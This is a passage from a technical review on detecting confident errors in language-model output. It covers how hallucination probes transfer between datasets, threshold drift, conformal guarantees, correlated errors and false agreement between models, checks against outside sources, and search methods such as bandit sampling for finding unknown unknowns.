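The rule can't distinguish good business descriptions from bad ones, yet it nearly matches the best detector. ReDeEP's results within each task suggest that much of its overall AUROC came from the same difference between tasks. For LLaMA-2 7B, the token version scored 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and only 0.395, worse than guessing, on business descriptions. A separate probe identified the business task perfectly from the model's activations, so the cue was available to any detector that used them, though this doesn't prove that every detector relied on it.

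Moving the detectors to another dataset made them nearly useless. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, a logistic-regression probe for LLaMA-2 7B had an AUROC of 0.686 when trained on SQuAD and 0.514 when trained on RAGTruth. The five methods transferred from RAGTruth to SQuAD scored between 0.485 and 0.552, and the three classifiers transferred from SQuAD to RAGTruth scored between 0.448 and 0.500. ReDeEP, which has settings to tune rather than a classifier to train, also transferred poorly. On a third dataset, Dolly, its AUROC for LLaMA-3 8B was 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

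Differences in labeling may explain part of the drop. People marked the errors in RAGTruth, while a language model compared the SQuAD answers with reference answers, so "error" may not mean the same thing in the two datasets. Dubanowska and colleagues also say their results don't rule out a detector that transfers.

### Whether the datasets differ enough

Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They trained a small network on activations from a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B and tested how well it transferred between four sets of questions: TriviaQA, NQ-Open, WebQuestions and MMLU-Pro. When the network was given only the question, most of the AUROCs on new datasets were between 0.72 and 0.88. When it was also given the answer, most were between 0.75 and 0.93. They chose the layer in advance rather than tuning it on the target dataset.

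These four datasets cover different topics, and only MMLU-Pro is multiple choice. But in all four, a model answers questions from memory, and GPT-4o labelled every answer using the same instructions. None involves a supplied document, a summary or a long report. The test therefore shows that a detector can transfer between sets of factual questions, but it doesn't contradict the failures to transfer between RAGTruth and SQuAD.

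The question-only version gives every answer to a question the same score, whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can only predict which questions the model tends to get wrong. Bhatnagar and colleagues say that their method detects a lack of knowledge but not systematic errors from false training data or mistakes in reasoning. Even if the scores transferred perfectly to unfamiliar text, checking by them would therefore leave many confident errors unfound.

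Other studies suggest that the size of the shift explains much of the disagreement. *TriLens* (2026) reports good transfer between four benchmarks, including TriviaQA and a version of SQuAD, with an AUROC of at least 0.79 in all 12 transfers. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tested probes across three sets of questions. The biomedical probe had the highest AUROC on its own dataset, 0.969, but transferred worst, at 0.626 and 0.646. A high score on the original text therefore does not guarantee that a probe will transfer.

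Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, used much more varied material, including legal cases, financial sentiment, moral judgments and flaws in code. Their classifiers were barely better than guessing outside the domain they were trained on. Some of these tasks have little to do with factual claims, so this was an unusually hard test.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, come closest to testing one detector on both small and large shifts. Their probe uses the activations of a second model as it reads a source, a question and an answer. They trained the probe on RAGTruth and tested it on another benchmark, HaluEval, using four different models as the reader. The AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on questions, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. RAGTruth also contains summaries, so training on the same task was not enough for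 the probe to transfer well.

| Study | What changed | AUROC on the original data | AUROC after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Set of factual questions | 0.82–0.94 | 0.72–0.93 for most pairs |
| *TriLens* | Benchmark | 0.91 on average | 0.85 on average |
| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | Set of questions | 0.70–0.97 | 0.63–0.87 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Benchmark, across three tasks | 0.88–0.89 | 0.64–0.94 |
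| Vaddi and Vaddi | Domain and type of task | 0.78 on average | 0.56 on average |

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, offer a possible reason for the failures. They measured the direction in a model's activations that runs from the average true answer to the average false one. The directions from two halves of one dataset, split by question category, had a cosine similarity of 0.85 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). Directions from different datasets had a similarity of only about 0.12. The models in this study read answers written by others. In a small trial, the direction learned from such answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers the model wrote itself. Lee and colleagues therefore see no conflict with *DRIFT*, which used a model's own answers.

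A long report differs more from a trivia question than one trivia set does from another. A reviewer should therefore assume that a detector built on short questions may fail on a long report, until a test on similar reports shows otherwise. The same caution applies when the model changes. In a pilot study with three models of about eight billion parameters, *CHORD* (2026) found that probes trained on one model performed close to chance on another. Even a small technical change can matter. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran their reader model at a different numerical precision, AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16.

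### A threshold that slips while the ranking holds

In the RAGTruth test set that Rathmayr and colleagues used, 34.9% of answers contained a hallucination. Flagging every answer with a risk above 50% worked almost as well as using the best possible threshold. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1. The largest reader model had an F1 score of 0.763.

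Only about 10% of the answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 contained a hallucination. The probe still ranked those answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.811 and 0.824, but its F1 score at the same threshold fell to about 0.40. Some of that drop would happen at any threshold, because false alarms make up more of the flagged answers when errors are rare, but the scores also no longer matched the real risk.

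A simple calculation shows how far a score can drift when only the error rate changes. The odds of an error are the chance that a claim is wrong divided by the chance that it is right, and

new odds = old odds × (overall odds in the new text ÷ overall odds in the old text)

An error rate of 34.9% corresponds to odds of 0.536, and a rate of 10% to odds of 0.111, which is 0.207 times as high. A score of 50% has odds of 1, so in the new text its odds fall to 0.207, a risk of about 17%. To flag only answers with a real risk of at least 50%, the reviewer would have to raise the threshold to about 83%.

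The opposite change, a rise in the error rate, is more dangerous. Suppose someone calibrated a score on reports in which 6% of claims were wrong, and a reviewer uses it on reports in which 20% are wrong. A claim with a score of 2% then has an actual risk of about 7.4%. Among 300 such claims, about 22 would be wrong instead of the expected six.

The formula assumes that right and wrong claims each get the same spread of scores as before. If a larger share of the errors are confident ones, the formula no longer works and the ranking gets worse.

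### When the scores look normal

A close match between the risk scores on new and old reports does not show that nothing has changed, because a confident error can have exactly the same score as a correct claim.

Suppose the 400-claim report covers regulations, some of which changed after the model's training data ended. The model outputs the old rules with the same confidence as before, so 31 unflagged claims that used to be right are now wrong.

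| | Before the rules changed | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Errors found among them | 15 | 15 |
| Errors among the 320 unflagged claims | 9 | 40 |
| Unflagged error rate | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| Triage recall | 62.5% | 27% |

All 400 scores and the number of errors the reviewer finds are the same in both cases. This is plausible, since *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* found that the usual risk signals perform close to chance on outdated answers.

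Ovadia and colleagues saw a similar result with text. They trained a classifier to sort messages into ten discussion topics, then gave it messages from ten other topics, so every answer it could give was wrong. Temperature scaling did not appear to raise the classifier's uncertainty much on these messages. A clear change in risk scores is still a good reason to investigate, but when there is no such change, only checking some of the unflagged claims can show whether errors have increased.

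### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a reviewer wants to flag at least 90% of wrong claims and has 99 wrong claims from earlier reports. The reviewer sorts them by risk score, sets the threshold at the tenth lowest score, and flags every claim at or above it. If a new wrong claim comes from the same source as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The reviewer misses it only if it takes one of the lowest ten places, so the chance of missing it is 10%.

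The argument holds even if the score is poor, but the threshold is then very low and the reviewer has to check most of the report. It does require the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. If 40% of the wrong claims in a new type of report score below the threshold, the reviewer will catch 60% of them instead of 90%. The calculation does not show this shortfall because it uses only the old claims.

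Some versions give more weight to the old claims that most resemble the new text. They work only if someone can estimate how the old claims differ from the new ones. If the difference is in how often the model is confidently wrong, it is hard to estimate without checking new claims.

Even when the old and new errors are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average over all errors. The 10% that the reviewer misses could include nearly every confident error. A reviewer who wants a guarantee for confident errors has to calibrate on them separately.

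### Starting on a new kind of text

1. **Label a fresh sample.** The reviewer repeats the blind test of the score on a random sample of the new text. If 18 of 300 sampled claims are wrong, a measured AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.92. That is enough to show that the ranking has not collapsed, but not to choose between two similar scores.

2. **Compare the score with a trivial predictor.** This could be the type of document, the length of the claim or the model's plain confidence. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) describes a trained detector that, after a move to a new model and a new dataset together, did not beat the new model's plain confidence on average. The reviewer should also compute the AUROC within each type of document. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe fell from 0.894 overall to an average of 0.859 within tasks, so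 most of its ability did not come from telling the tasks apart. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.664 on the same answers, but comparing only answers of similar length lowered the probe's AUROC just to 0.881.

3. **Replace or retrain the score if its ranking has failed.** A few hundred labels may be too few for retraining. With 500 examples from a new dataset, Lee and colleagues' adapted probes averaged 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained fully on that dataset. The type of example matters as well as the number. Rathmayr and colleagues got better results from 15,090 labelled answers in the right format than from a set at least six times larger that lacked the source documents.

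4. **Set a new threshold.** If the ranking holds, the reviewer can choose the threshold on one half of the sample and measure precision and recall on the other. A threshold tested on the same claims used to choose it will look better than it is. Any correction for overconfidence also has to come from the new sample.

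## Adding a second model or an outside source

A risk score based on one model can't separate a wrong claim from a right one if the model is in the same state for both. To find such errors, a reviewer has to compare the claims with something else, such as a second model, a database or a fresh calculation. The comparison exposes an error only if the second check gives a different answer. If two models learned the same misconception, the second will confirm the first one's error, and the reviewer will trust a false claim more than before.

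### False agreement

False agreement occurs when two models or checkers both accept the same false claim. Its rate depends on how often each errs and how much their errors overlap.

Take a large set of false claims. Let p₁ be the share that the first model accepts, p₂ the share that the second accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Give each model a 1 for every false claim it accepts and a 0 for every one it rejects. The covariance of the two sets of marks is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The product is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the false-agreement rate:

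covariance = false agreement − p₁·p₂

The covariance also equals ρ times the two standard deviations, and a mark that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Therefore

false agreement = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, the false-agreement rate is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. The rate can't exceed the smaller error rate, so its maximum is 5%, which occurs when the first model shares every error the second one makes. The correlation is then about 0.69 instead of 1, because the first model makes twice as many errors as the second.

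| Overlap | ρ | False agreement | Share of the first model's errors that the second repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Partly shared errors | 0.28 | 2.3% | 23% |
| Fully shared errors | 0.69 | 5% | 50% |

The two models have the same error rates in every row, but the second model misses ten times as many of the first model's errors in the last row as in the first row. A reviewer who knows only the second model's accuracy can't tell which row applies.

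### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards to compare pairs of models on the multiple-choice questions both got wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

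Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The regression for HELM implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. For two such models one standard deviation below average, it would be about 52%.

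The study doesn't establish why accurate models agree more. They may have stopped making careless errors, so most of their remaining errors are on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Their developers may also have trained them on much the same text.

Mistakes in the answer key could also account for some of the agreement, because two models that both find the true answer then count as sharing an error. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But such questions were rare in a test of more than 12,000, so they can't explain most of the agreement.

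Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent, so raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. The researchers' measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

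A CAPA score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 means they agree completely. Among 130 models, those with higher accuracy had higher CAPA scores with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Scores were only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A model that checks a close relative is therefore likely to flag too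 few errors.

Some evidence suggests that newer models from different companies share confident errors. In a small test on hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions both missed. The count was 10 of 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.7, though the Opus result could be chance. On these shared errors, each model also tended to give the same answer when asked again, so scores based on repetition would have rated many of them as safe.

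### Fifteen models judging the same claims

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana measured false agreement directly in 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, which covered short factual statements, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one sentence follows from another, and the sentiment of film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of two models and a dataset.

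The researchers obtained each model's verdict in two ways. They asked the model whether the claim was true and measured the probability it assigned to "Yes", and they also applied a probe to the model's activations. Their simplest type, the mass-mean probe, uses the direction from the average activation for false claims to the average for true ones.

With text outputs, both models accepted 30.2% of the false claims, partly because many models tend to answer "Yes" to everything. For a fairer comparison, the researchers raised the thresholds until the text outputs accepted as many claims as the probes did.

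| | Text outputs | Mass-mean probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement, as a share of false claims | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part due to error rates alone (p₁·p₂) | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part due to correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Average correlation ρ | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The probes reduced false agreement because they were more accurate. Their errors overlapped at least as much as those of the text outputs. Logistic-regression probes gave a similar result, with 8.8% false agreement compared with 14.5% for text outputs at a matched threshold. The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on labelled claims, while the text outputs had no training for the task.

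On average, disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the errors made by the more accurate one. Suppose a second model exposed the same share of the nine unflagged errors in the 400-claim report, and also wrongly rejected 10% of the 311 correct unflagged claims. The reviewer would have about 35 disagreements to check and would find three or four of the errors, leaving five or six unfound. That is about one error per ten checks, compared with one per 36 for claims picked at random from the 320 unflagged ones.

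Pairing models from different families helped very little. With mass-mean probes, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The effect is small because, according to the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and the choice of family changes only part of that half.

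False agreement varied far more between pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%. A reviewer will therefore learn more by testing a particular pair on claims with known answers than by choosing models from two different developers.

The researchers also trained a detector on both models' activations to find the false claims among those that both models accepted. With mass-mean probes, its AUROC averaged 0.82 when they trained and tested it on the same dataset. When they trained it on four datasets and tested it on the fifth, the AUROC fell to about 0.65, and in 67 of 428 combinations it did worse than chance. On short factual statements, checking the tenth of jointly accepted claims that the detector ranked riskiest found 78% of the false ones when it was trained on the same dataset and 38% when it was trained on the other four.

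The detector did slightly better when it read activations from only the better model instead of both. Ranking the same claims with ordinary logistic truth probes reached 0.90. Shared errors were easier to find with a more accurate probe than with a pair of probes, at least on familiar text.

### A lower bound from opposite claims

Calculating all these rates requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues also give a lower bound on false agreement that needs no answer key. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, they pair the claim that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two with the claim that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which one it is.

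In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them, so the rate of false agreement is 10%. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim, a contradiction that can be detected without an answer key. Counting these contradictions gives a lower bound of 6% on false agreement, but leaves the other four shared errors undetected.

The bound misses consistent errors because they produce no contradiction. A model that is sure 61 is larger than 72 will reject the claim that 61 is smaller, so it accepts one claim and rejects the other, as a correct model would. If a second model does the same, the answers alone can't show whether both models are right or both are wrong. Confident errors are likely to be consistent in this way, so the bound probably works worst on the errors that triage also misses.

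The results support this. Text outputs with their original thresholds often accepted both claims, and the bound accounted for 71% to 98% of their false agreement, depending on the dataset. After the researchers corrected for the tendency to answer "Yes", its share fell to 30% to 78%. For mass-mean probes on passage questions, the bound accounted for only 5% of false agreement, while in 73% of cases both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. A bound near zero can therefore mean either that two models share few errors or that the errors they share are consistent.

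To use the method on the 400-claim report, a reviewer would write an opposite for each unflagged claim and put both versions to both models. The opposite of "The company was founded in 1942" should be "The company was not founded in 1942" rather than "The company was founded in 1943", because the company may have been founded in neither year. The result shows how often the two models accept the same falsehood on this kind of text. It isn't a count of errors in the report, because the false claim in a pair may be the one the reviewer wrote.

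### Why another study found only 9.6% of errors repeated

Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors, while Kim and colleagues found 60% agreement. The figures differ largely because the two studies counted different things.

| Study | Starting point | What counts as a match | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Questions both models got wrong | Both chose the same wrong option | 60% |
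| Tan and colleagues | Questions on which one model made a self-consistent error | The other model consistently made the same error | 9.6% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | All false claims | Both probes accepted the claim | 9.1% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, both types of probe | False claims that the more accurate probe accepted | The other probe accepted the claim too | 57% to 61% |

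The first two rates can describe the same pair of models. Suppose one model makes 200 self-consistent errors, and a second model gets 60 of those questions wrong. The second model gives the same wrong answer as the first on 36 of the 60, which is 60%. It gives that answer in every sample on 18 of those 36, which is 9% of the original 200. Kim and colleagues' method leaves out the 140 questions that the second model got right, even though the second model's answers to those questions would expose the first model's errors.

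Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate two of these steps. They consider questions that at least one of two models got wrong. For these questions, the chance that the models share a wrong answer is the chance that both are wrong times the chance that their answers match when both are wrong. Changing the second model can alter either chance.

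The studies also used different tasks. Kim and colleagues' questions offered only a few wrong options, while Tan and colleagues' models wrote their own answers, which could differ in many more ways. The study of true and false claims allowed only two verdicts, so two wrong verdicts on a claim always matched. Tan and colleagues' second model was also much larger than the first, which probably gave it knowledge the first lacked.

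For a reviewer, this suggests having the second model answer the question itself instead of judging the first model's answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) compared these approaches on small models, along with a third in which the second model reads the first one's answer and a program measures the probability that the second model assigns to its words. If the first model wrongly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, the second may give "1942" a low probability. The table shows AUROCs for pairs in which the second model was more accurate by at least five percentage points.

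| What the second model does | General knowledge | Trivia | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says whether the first answer is correct | 0.518 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Reads the first answer, and its surprise is the score | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Answers the question, and a program compares the answers | 0.756 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

Asking the second model for a verdict was barely better than guessing on the first two sets. Having it answer separately worked best on all three, but takes more computation. Measuring its surprise is a compromise that needs less computation, but it can fail when the two models lack the same knowledge. When Qwen 7B checked Mistral 7B on trivia with supplied passages, it had an AUROC of 0.42, while Mistral's own uncertainty reached 0.847. The two models had almost the same accuracy. Replacing the first model's risk score with a second model's opinion is justified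 only if a test shows that the second one is better.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) added disagreement between models to a score based on one model's repeated answers. The combined score ranked answers better across ten long-form tasks, and the disagreement between models flagged confident errors that the model repeated across its answers.

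### Adding more than one model

More models help less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

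By the same formula, adding any number of models with that correlation would provide at most about 2.6 votes. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 29 of them. "Wrong" here means different from the majority of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves. Some of the 29 may therefore be matters of opinion, but a unanimous panel still doesn't prove that a claim is right.

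Correlations between pairs of models can't show how often all the models in a larger group will fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 17 models in one group failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate estimated from correlations. By contrast, each of 130 hard science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models.

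A panel of models is more useful for raising objections than for voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so that option often won the vote. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A reviewer who checked every question on which the models disagreed could have caught almost every error, but might have had to check most of the questions.

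*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) also concludes that agreement between models is weak evidence of correctness, while disagreement is a strong reason to investigate. In its test project, a faulty translation passed every check until a second model, which the developers were trying out to save money, disagreed with the first.

Differences in how models write may help a reviewer choose among them. Tieman and Markou combined two models' answers to ordinary chat questions and measured how much a compression program could shorten them. Answers with similar structure compress well together. Groups of five models chosen to differ most on this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of equally accurate models. The gain is modest, but the method needs no answer key.

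### Checking against an outside source

An outside source can expose errors that every available model shares, because its answer doesn't have to come from a model's memory. A reviewer can search for documents about a claim (retrieval), look up a record in a database, or repeat a calculation, and each method can catch different errors.

| Confident error | Second model | Outside source |
|---|---|---|
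| A mistake peculiar to one model | Often exposes it | A search or database lookup exposes it |
| A misconception copied from text to text | Often repeats it | A search may repeat it, but the original record exposes it |
| A fact that has since changed | Repeats it if its training text is also too old | A current source with a date exposes it |
| Wrong arithmetic | Exposes it if its own calculation is right | Recomputation exposes it |
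| Correct arithmetic on a wrong figure | May accept it | Recomputation repeats it, but the document that supplied the figure exposes it |
| An invented reference | May accept it | A search of publication indexes exposes most cases |

Recomputation is the most reliable of these for the errors it covers. Suppose a model writes in a report that revenue rose 12%, from $80 million to $92 million. A calculator gives 15%, however confident the model was. But if the earlier figure should have been $84 million, the calculator will still give 15%, while the true gain is about 9.5%. The reviewer therefore also has to check the inputs against the original accounts.

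A database is best for checking claims that correspond to a single record, such as a company's registration date. The record can be wrong or out of date, as publishers' records sometimes were when Denny and colleagues checked references. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look further but doesn't prove an error.

Retrieval covers the widest range of claims but is the most likely to repeat a misconception, since the search may return the same text the model learned it from. Suppose a reference work lists 10,000 dates, of which 100 are wrong. A model trained on it repeats 80 of the wrong dates and gets another 120 wrong that the reference work has right. Checking the model's dates against the reference work exposes those 120 errors but appears to confirm the other 80, so a source that is 99% accurate misses 40% of the model's errors. The check also wrongly flags the 20 dates that the model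 has right and the reference work has wrong.

Adding more sources doesn't help if they copied from each other. Ten web pages that repeat one mistaken article amount to one source, just as nine similar models amount to about two independent votes. The reviewer needs to trace the claim to a record made independently of the others, such as a court filing, a company's accounts or the data behind a study. When everyone seems to agree on a claim, this may be the only check that can find an error.

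Even good evidence helps only if the checker reads it correctly, and the checker is often another model. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 real-world claims, using evidence that human fact-checkers had collected, mixed with unrelated passages. A model with nine billion parameters gave the right verdict on 186 claims. A model from the same family with three times as many parameters got 156 right, mainly because it declined to decide more often.

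They also tested a procedure in which some models proposed findings with quotations, a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine, and another model judged what each one established. When this procedure reached a verdict, it was right 77% to 81% of the time, so a genuine quotation doesn't guarantee that the checker understood it. Using a larger model or one from another family as the final judge didn't make the verdicts more accurate or more independent of a single model's verdicts.

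The researchers then removed the relevant evidence and left only the unrelated passages. The models should have declined to judge any of the claims, but they still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of them. Some of these verdicts probably came from memory, which would let a shared misconception affect a check that seems to rely on documents. Before trusting an automated checker, a reviewer can give it claims with irrelevant documents and count how many it still accepts or rejects.

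## Searching deliberately for confident errors

An outside source can expose a confident error only if someone checks that claim against it, and a low risk score gives the reviewer no reason to. Since 2011, researchers have developed methods for deliberately finding such errors. Most assume that confident errors come in groups with a common cause, so finding one helps find others. The early methods were for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, but a reviewer can apply the same ideas to the unflagged claims in a long report.

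### Paying people to find failures

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost turned the search into a paid game in *Beat the Machine* (2011; longer version 2015). They were testing a classifier that detects hate speech on web pages so that companies can avoid advertising there. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of page, a random 20,000 pages will include about 20 with hate speech, and the classifier will miss about one of them. To find that page, a reviewer would have to read all 20,000, including about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had marked as hateful.

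Attenberg and colleagues instead asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to submit pages they thought the classifier would get wrong. Trusted judges then decided what each page contained. Workers earned one cent for every five pages and a bonus of up to 50 cents for each error they found.

The first design failed because the judges took between a few minutes and a few hours to respond, so workers couldn't tell whether they were playing well. The researchers then showed workers the classifier's verdict immediately. Workers responded by submitting the easiest errors to find, which were harmless pages marked as hateful. Some cheated by submitting random pages and always claiming that the classifier was wrong.

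The researchers fixed most of this with two changes. They split the game into separate tasks for the two kinds of error, which let the program reject many useless submissions at once. They also made the bonus proportional to the classifier's confidence, up to 50 cents for an error made with 100% confidence. Workers also got a small bonus for a page the classifier had judged correctly but with little confidence.

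For comparison, other people checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each confidence band. This common practice finds more errors than a plain random sample because it includes more low-confidence pages.

| Classifier | Errors among pages sampled by confidence | Errors among pages workers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

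These percentages probably overstate the workers' success, because the workers saw the classifier's output before submitting a page and could discard pages it got right. The kind of error they found is better evidence for the method. In a quarter of the workers' errors, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless, while most errors in the comparison sample were near misses. Checking only the least confident pages would have found more errors than either method, but no unknown unknowns.

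The researchers also tested whether the errors the workers found were isolated or followed a pattern. They trained a new classifier on some of the workers' pages, and it classified the rest fairly well, which suggests a pattern. It did poorly on the errors from the comparison sample, and a classifier trained on that sample did poorly on the workers' errors. The two methods were therefore finding different kinds of errors.

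To use this method on a report, a reviewer could ask a specialist to question the AI system that wrote it and try to get confident wrong answers. The wrong answers would expose weaknesses in the system rather than errors in the report, so the reviewer would then have to look for similar claims in the text.

### Choosing which group to sample

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed the first algorithm to search for confident errors. It picks predictions for a person to check and uses each result to decide where to look next. The person only judges whether each prediction is right. In their tests, the search covered predictions made with over 65% confidence in one category where mistakes were harmful, and the person could check 20% of them.

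The algorithm first divides the predictions into groups, each with a short description, such as reviews that contain "best" but not "boring". A good set of descriptions groups items with similar features and confidence, and keeps dissimilar items apart. Finding the best set would take too long, so the algorithm repeatedly adds the description that covers the most remaining items relative to its penalty score, until every item belongs to a group.

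It then treats the choice of group as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines, who must divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might pay better. Here each group is a machine and each check is a play, with this reward:

reward = (1 for a confident error, 0 otherwise) − 0.2 × cost of the check

The cost runs from 0 to 1. For text, it depended on length. For images, it was always 1, so finding an error earned 0.8 and checking a correct prediction lost 0.2.

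The algorithm checks one item from each group and after that always picks the group with the highest score:

score = average reward + √(2 ln *T* ÷ *n*)

*T* is the total number of checks so far and *n* is the number in that group. The square root is large for groups with few checks, so the algorithm keeps returning to them until it has reason to give up. Suppose group A has produced two errors in five checks and group B has produced none. Ignoring costs, the scores would develop like this:

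| Checks in group B, all correct | Score of A | Score of B | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.89 | B |
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.39 | B |
| 3 | 1.31 | 1.18 | A |

Each check also removes an item from its group, so early results become less relevant and the algorithm gives them less weight. A result from when a group had 20 unchecked items counts half as much once 10 remain.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on sentences from film reviews, sentences that were either opinion or fact, Amazon reviews, and photographs of cats and dogs. They created confident errors by removing some kinds of examples from the training data or, for Amazon, by training on reviews of electronics and testing on reviews of books. The errors were more concentrated in the method's groups than in random groups of the same sizes, with the entropy of their distribution across groups 32% to 37% lower.

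They compared strategies by regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best group. Their bandit had the lowest regret on three of the four datasets, but a standard bandit did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. The complete method also beat random checking and checking the least confident predictions first. In the photographs, one group was white chihuahuas, another white cats and another brown dogs. The training data had included white cats but no white or brown dogs, and the algorithm soon used most of its checks on the dogs.

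The method works only if confident errors are concentrated in certain groups and the features used for grouping separate those groups from the rest. The researchers note that without useful features, no algorithm can do better than blind search. The tests favoured the method because they removed whole kinds of example from the training data, which makes the resulting errors cluster.

### Rewarding errors that cover more ground

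A bandit algorithm that gets the same reward for every error will keep searching where it found the last one. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, found that the best strategy under that reward returned very similar cat pictures, mostly striped tabbies near a cage. A reviewer learns very little from the fifth such picture. The reward also does not account for how well the errors show the extent of a weakness, or how many predictions the weakness affects.

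Their alternative scores the whole set of errors found so far by how well it covers the confident predictions:

utility = Σ (confidence of a prediction × its similarity to the nearest error found)

The sum runs over all the confident predictions, and similarity runs from 0 to 1. Suppose ten predictions, each with 90% confidence, fall into a group of six and a group of four. Similarity is 0.8 within a group and 0 between groups. An error in the group of six has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.8 to the other five, so finding it gives a utility of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A second error in the same group adds only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, because it already has a similarity of 0.8 to the first. An error in the group of four would add 0.9 × 3.4 = 3.06, which is a strong reason to search that group next.

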